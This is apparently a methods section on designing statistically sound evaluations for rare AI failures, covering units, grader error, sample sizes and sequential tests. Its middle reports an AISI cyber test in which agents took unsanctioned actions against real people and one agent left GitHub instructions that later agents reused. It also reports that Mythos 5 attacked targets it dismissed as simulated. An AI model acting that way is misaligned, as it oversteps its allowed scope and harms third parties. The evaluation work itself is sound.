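Before collecting any outputs, an evaluator makes most of the choices that determine whether the evaluation can detect a rare failure. The evaluator names the failure and the decision that depends on it, chooses the unit, the score, the test and the sample size, and fixes them all before looking at any results. The order matters because each choice limits the next. For example, a developer who has already trained one model per arm can no longer use training runs as the unit.

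### The failure and the decision

Graders can check a failure defined as "the agent deletes a file outside the project it is working on", but "unsafe behavior" is too vague to test because two graders could disagree about many cases.

The same failure can call for different evaluations. Suppose a developer will release a coding agent only if it deletes outside files in fewer than one task in 10,000. The developer needs an upper limit on one failure rate, which doesn't require a control arm. By the rule of three, 30,000 independent tasks without a deletion would be enough. But if the developer wants to know whether a new training method makes deletions more common, 30,000 tasks without a deletion in each arm would not show whether it does.

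The decision also determines how small an effect the evaluation has to detect. Suppose the control agent deletes outside files once per 1,000 tasks. If the developer would abandon the new method only for a tenfold increase, about 1,100 tasks per arm give 80% power. If the developer would abandon it for a doubling, the same power requires about 23,500 tasks per arm.

### Choosing independent units

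A claim about a training method is about future training runs, so the unit of analysis has to be the run. If failure rates vary between runs with a standard deviation of three percentage points, the difference between two arms with one run each has a standard error of 4.2 points, no matter how many outputs the evaluator samples. Detecting a true difference of five points would take about seven runs per arm, even if the evaluator knew each run's failure rate exactly.

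*Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) shows that an evaluation can have very many outputs but few units. The study fine-tuned GPT-4o and twelve open models on insecure computer code, which can make a model express harmful goals on unrelated questions, and evaluated more than a million responses. Only two of the twelve open models developed the problem consistently across random seeds. The exact 95% confidence interval for that proportion is 2% to 48%. Even this wide interval assumes that the twelve models are independent, though they come from only four families.

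Events within one run are not independent either. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) gave seven models a cybersecurity challenge with open internet access and the developers' misuse filters switched off. AISI's *Incident Report*, published that August, lists 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organizations, all in ten of the 122 runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run.

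Mythos 5 had 43 runs and GPT-5.6 Sol had 35. If the 19 actions were independent and equally likely in every run of either model, Mythos 5 would account for 17 or more of them 0.16% of the time. If we count bad runs instead of actions, Mythos 5 had nine and GPT-5.6 Sol had one, which gives a one-sided Fisher p-value of 1.7%, about ten times higher.

Even 1.7% is too low, because the runs also influenced each other. One agent left public messages on GitHub with instructions for reusing its accounts and files, and later agents found and used them. AISI concludes that the 19 actions "were not separate incidents" and came mainly from one agent's sustained activity. The nine Mythos 5 runs may therefore provide little more information than one independent observation. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions also led the agent to believe that it could not solve the task without going beyond its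 scope.

A shared test environment can link the results of competing developers. Help Net Security's *AI agent deception moves from theory to reality in UK cyber tests* (2026) reports that misconfigured environments let models from Anthropic and OpenAI reach the open internet during tests by the same private firm, Irregular.

An evaluator can prevent this kind of contact by giving every run a fresh, sealed copy of the environment. After the incident, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, ran new experiments in simulated versions of the original evaluation. Simulations allow many repetitions, but they make a model's behavior harder to interpret. Mythos 5 frequently reasoned, as it had in the original incident, that its targets were part of the simulation, and it gave invalid reasons. It also frequently attacked in situations where it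 said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating such behavior as important evidence even when the model reasons that the situation is simulated.

### Scores and grading errors

A severity scale lets rank tests and TVaR take into account how bad each failure is, provided that it reserves higher scores for failures worse than the ordinary ones. If ordinary failures already get the highest score, no test on the scores can detect that some of them became catastrophic. A pass-or-fail grade is simpler and often easier to check, but it records only how many failures occurred.

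When failures are rare, the grader's false alarms can easily outnumber the real cases. Suppose one output in 10,000 is a failure and the grader wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless outputs. A million outputs then contain 100 failures and about 1,000 false alarms.

False alarms also make it much harder to compare two arms. With a perfect grader, detecting a rise in the failure rate from zero to 1 in 10,000 takes about 79,000 trials per arm. With a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, detecting the same rise means distinguishing a flag rate of 0.10% from one of 0.11%, which takes about 1.65 million trials per arm. A change in the model's style that raised the false-alarm rate from 0.10% to 0.11% would be indistinguishable from that rise in failures.

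A standard correction, which Rogan and Gladen published in 1978, starts from the share of outputs that the grader flags:

m = r × p + f × (1 − p),

where *p* is the true failure rate, *r* is the share of failures that the grader catches (its sensitivity or recall), and *f* is its false-alarm rate. Solving for *p* gives

p = (m − f) / (r − f).

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) applies this formula to language models used as graders and estimates *r* and *f* from a smaller set of outputs with known correct labels. *Noisy but Valid* (2026) uses the same relationship to test whether a failure rate is below a limit. With a limit of one in 10,000, an *r* of 80% and an *f* of 0.1%, the flag rate has to be below 0.108%. A system that never failed would have a flag rate of 0.100%, so the decision depends on a difference of 0.008 percentage points.

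The correction is therefore of little use for very rare failures, because the evaluator would have to know the false-alarm rate *f* almost exactly. If *f* is 0.1%, people would have to check about ten million harmless outputs to estimate it with a standard error of 0.001 percentage points, which is a tenth of the failure rate.

Having people review only the flagged outputs takes far fewer resources. With 79,000 outputs per arm, the grader flags about 79 in the control arm and 87 in the treated arm. A careful reviewer who does not know which arm each output came from can read all 166 and remove the false alarms, which brings the required sample back to about 79,000 per arm.

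*Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that does something similar at the social media company Pinterest. The system uses a language model as the grader to estimate each day what share of views goes to content that breaks a policy. Missed violations can lower the estimate by no more than the share missed, while false alarms can multiply it many times, so the company tunes its grader mainly to avoid false alarms. When the estimate jumps, the system grades the same items again and sends the most influential flagged ones to experts before anyone accepts the change as real. The experts usually find that the false alarms are borderline cases, not harmless ones.

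Reviewing flagged outputs cannot reveal the failures that the grader missed. *Catching One in Five* (2026) examined a language model that graded customer transaction agents' conversations and caught only about 18% to 22% of the failure patterns. In one dataset the grader flagged nothing, and no correction formula can recover a failure rate from zero flags. If a grader catches one failure in five, the evaluator needs five times as many trials, or about 395,000 per arm in the example above.

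A random check of unflagged outputs can leave a high upper limit on the rate of missed failures. If a person reads 1,000 of them and finds no failures, the limit is still 0.3%, which is 30 times the failure rate in the example. Dobi and colleagues sample suspicious content more often but give every item some chance of selection, then divide each item's contribution to the estimate by that chance. An evaluator could choose unflagged outputs for review in the same way, using a second grader's suspicion scores. This is a form of importance sampling, so it can miss failures that look harmless to both graders.

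Missed failures are most misleading when the intervention makes failures harder to recognize. If the grader catches 80% of failures in the control arm but only 40% in the treated arm, an unchanged failure rate appears to fall by half. The evaluator can check for such a difference by planting known failures, written in the style of each arm, among the outputs to grade.

Where possible, a program should check the outcome directly, for instance by comparing the files on a computer before and after a task. *ScopeBench* (2026), a benchmark that tests whether AI agents stay within the limits of an assignment, reports program-verifiable violations as a lower bound, then adds those that only a language-model grader flagged. Because this grader flags too much, the paper presents the corrected rate only as a check on how much grading errors could matter.

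### Testing the average and the tail together

An evaluator who does not know whether an intervention will affect every case slightly or a few cases severely can plan a test for each possibility. The two tests can split the 5% error allowance, as an overall test and a subgroup test can, with 4% for comparing averages and 1% for counting scores above a fixed threshold.

Splitting the allowance between the two tests adds little to the required sample. In our calculations for the running example, testing the average at 4% raises its sample by about 7%, from 1,950 to 2,080 cases per arm. Testing the count of scores above 4 at 1% raises its sample from about 470 to 610, because when the control arm has no such scores, a significant result requires at least eight in the treated arm instead of six. An even split would reduce the count's sample to about 540 but raise the average's to 21% above the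 original 1,950.

If every score rises by 0.1 instead, comparing averages at the 4% significance level needs about 1,680 cases per arm. An evaluator with 1,700 cases per arm therefore has at least 80% power against either pattern. A single Stephenson rank test with *s* = 10 would need about 2,800. The pair of tests is weaker against effects between these two patterns. If affected cases rose by only two standard deviations, about 2% of them would score above 4, and the test that counts such scores would almost never detect the change.

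### More prompts or more outputs

For *n* independent prompts with *k* outputs each, the variance of the average failure rate is (V₁ + V₂/k)/n, where V₁ reflects differences between prompts and V₂ the randomness of single outputs. If the evaluator can afford *T* outputs in total, then n = T/k and the variance becomes

(k × V₁ + V₂) / T.

*Language Model Maps for Prompt-Response Distributions via Log-Likelihood Vectors* (2026) points out that this is lowest when *k* is 1. If new prompts cost nothing, the evaluator should use as many as possible and sample one response to each.

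Often a new prompt is expensive because an expert has to write it. If it costs as much as *c* outputs, the best number of outputs per prompt is about

√(c × V₂ / V₁).

V₁ and V₂ are almost equal for the earlier model that fails half the time on 2% of prompts and never on the rest. If a prompt costs as much as 25 outputs, the evaluator should sample about five outputs from each prompt.

More outputs per prompt also help when the supply of prompts is fixed. In Miller's example with 198 questions, sampling ten answers per question instead of one reduces the smallest detectable difference between two models from 13.2 to 7.5 percentage points. Sampling one answer to each of 1,980 different questions would reduce it to about 4.2 points.

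Published measurements seem to differ on which source of variation is larger. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) found that differences between questions caused 80% of the variance on the multiple-choice benchmark MMLU, while the wording of the instructions caused only 2.7%. Its planning method therefore used all the available questions before adding new wordings. But Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, compared many pairs of models on the same questions and found that randomness in individual answers usually contributed more than the choice of questions. In one comparison of two training runs on software problems, the standard error from the choice of problems was about a sixth of that from random answers.

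The two results are consistent because they concern different quantities. Pairing removes most of the variation in difficulty but leaves the variation in the *effect* from question to question, which is small when two similar models differ slightly on every question.

A tail effect varies a lot between prompts, so extra outputs per prompt do less to reduce the uncertainty. Suppose the model never fails in the control condition, and the intervention makes it fail half the time on 2% of prompts. With one output per prompt, a paired comparison needs about 780 prompts for 80% power. With ten outputs per prompt, it needs about 420 prompts, but more than five times as many outputs in total. Even with unlimited outputs per prompt, it needs about 390 prompts, because the sample has to include enough affected ones. If the intervention instead causes a 1% failure rate on every prompt, only the total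 number of outputs matters, and 780 are enough however the evaluator divides them between prompts.

An evaluator can combine breadth and depth by sampling every prompt once and then drawing many more samples from the prompts that failed. The first pass estimates the average failure rate. Only the second-pass outputs should count toward each failing prompt's rate, because the evaluator chose those prompts for their first-pass failures. Testing whether those rates changed also requires new outputs from both arms.

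Methods that choose the next prompt automatically can leave much of a test set unexamined. In *Sequential Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior* (2025), an adaptive method was tested on JailbreakBench, a set of harmful requests. After generating as many outputs as there were prompts, it had sampled only 26% of the prompts. After three times as many outputs, it had sampled 76%. Until the method samples a prompt, its estimate for that prompt comes entirely from the evaluator's initial assumptions. If an intervention affects 2% of prompts, the method could easily have sampled none of them.

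### Fixing the plan and stopping early

Before looking at any results, the evaluator should write down the definition of the failure, the unit, the grader and its instructions, the threshold, the tests and each one's share of the error allowance, the sample size, and the decision each result would lead to. Some changes to this plan are harmless if they are made before anyone knows which arm is which, as when Hong and colleagues replaced the main test in their biology trial after successes proved rare. If the evaluator corrects the grader's instructions after seeing some flagged outputs, the corrected grader must rescore every output in both arms.

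The plan also has to specify when the evaluation may stop. If nothing has changed, an evaluator who tests the data after each fifth of the sample and stops at the first p-value below 5% will get a false positive about 14% of the time.

Group sequential tests control the false positive rate across a few planned looks at the data by setting a stricter threshold for each look. With five looks, Pocock's method requires a p-value below about 1.6% at each, and the maximum sample has to be about 23% larger to keep 80% power. O'Brien and Fleming's method starts with an extremely strict threshold and ends close to the usual 5%, so the maximum sample grows by only about 3%. *Stop Guessing When to Stop Testing* (2026) adapts both methods to comparisons of AI models. Their thresholds assume that the test statistics are roughly normally distributed, so they are unreliable when an early look contains only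 a few failures.

Betting tests, like the one Richter and colleagues used to detect changes in behavior, work with very small counts and let an evaluator check the results after every output. Suppose the evaluator collects independent pairs of outputs, one from each arm, and ignores every pair with the same result in both, as in McNemar's test. The evaluator starts with a wealth of 1 and multiplies it by 1.8 whenever only the treated output fails and by 0.2 whenever only the control output fails. If nothing has changed, the multiplier averages 1, and the probability that wealth ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20 by Ville's inequality, which *Bayes, E-values and Testing* (2026) uses to justify this kind of monitoring.

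For a two-sided test, a second bettor uses the opposite multipliers, and either bettor's wealth must reach 40 instead of 20. Seven treated failures and no control failures are enough, since they give a wealth of 1.8⁷, or about 61, while six give only 34. A Fisher test with a fixed sample needs six, so being able to stop at any time requires one more failure. When failures are scores above 4 in the running example, the betting test needs up to 540 cases per arm for 80% power, compared with 470 for the Fisher test, but the seventh failure appears after about 415 on average.

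*Anytime-valid testing with e-values and confirmatory adaptive designs* (2026) notes that a test of this form is equivalent to Abraham Wald's sequential probability ratio test from the 1940s, without Wald's lower threshold for accepting that there is no effect. The evaluator can still stop when the budget runs out, because stopping without a positive result cannot produce a false positive. Repeated looks at the data can also be a problem for Bayesian methods. *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (2026), a review of recent statistical practice, reports that these methods are immune to stopping rules only under specific conditions, contrary to common belief.

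When many comparisons are easy, stopping early can eliminate the need for most of the answers in an evaluation. *Rank Confidence Sequences* (2026) used results from 395 language models to determine which belonged in the top three on MMLU. Evaluating each model only until its status was clear required 6.2% of the full set of answers. For the twenty highest-scoring models alone, it required 31%.

Sequential tests still require independent units. *Martingale Doppelgänger-Eval* (2026), a test of whether AI models understand price charts, bets on whole episodes instead of single answers because answers within an episode depend on each other. In the AISI evaluation, betting on each unsanctioned action would have produced repeated wins from one agent's activity. The test must also remain valid if an evaluation is stopped for safety reasons, as when AISI's staff ended all the runs within an hour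 of the first security alert.

### Matching the test to the failure

The last column gives the number of cases needed per arm for the running example, at 80% power and a two-sided 5% level. A dash means the running example does not fit the test's setting.

| Failure pattern | Statistic | Data it needs | Main weakness | Cases per arm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every case gets slightly worse, or total harm matters | Comparison of averages | A score for every case | Misses effects on a few cases | 1,950 |
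| A few cases get much worse, and a meaningful threshold exists | Fisher's test on cases above the threshold | A threshold fixed in advance | Very weak against small general shifts | 460 to 470 |
| Either of the above | Average at 4%, count above 4 at 1% | A score and a fixed threshold | Weak against moderate effects on a few cases | 2,080 for the average, 610 for the count |
| A few cases get worse, with no obvious threshold | Stephenson rank test, or several combined | Scores with few ties at the top | Depends on the choice of *s* and on the top few cases | 2,200 (*s* = 10), 570 (*s* = 60) |
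| The size of the worst outcomes matters | TVaR of the worst 10% | Severity scores with a meaningful scale | One grading error can change the result | 500 |
| The distribution changes in an unknown way | Largest standardized gap | Scores from both arms | Less power than a well-chosen threshold | 1,000 |
| The same prompts fail repeatedly | McNemar's test | Pass or fail for both arms on the same prompts | Little gain when failures strike at random | — |
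| A few known prompts change, or gains cancel losses | Bonferroni or higher criticism across prompts | Many outputs per prompt in both arms | Related prompts can cause false positives | — |
| One kind of prompt is affected | Permutation search over groups | Features fixed before the model answers | Finds little if the effect is spread evenly | 350 (50 topics) |
| Failures are too rare to count | Importance sampling or extrapolation | Usually token probabilities | Can miss whole forms of failure | — |
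| Harm could exceed anything yet observed | Generalized Pareto fit | Hundreds to thousands of exceedances | Depends on the threshold and the scale | — |
| Some training runs turn out badly | Fisher's or a permutation test on runs | Several training runs per arm | Low power, because runs are expensive | — |
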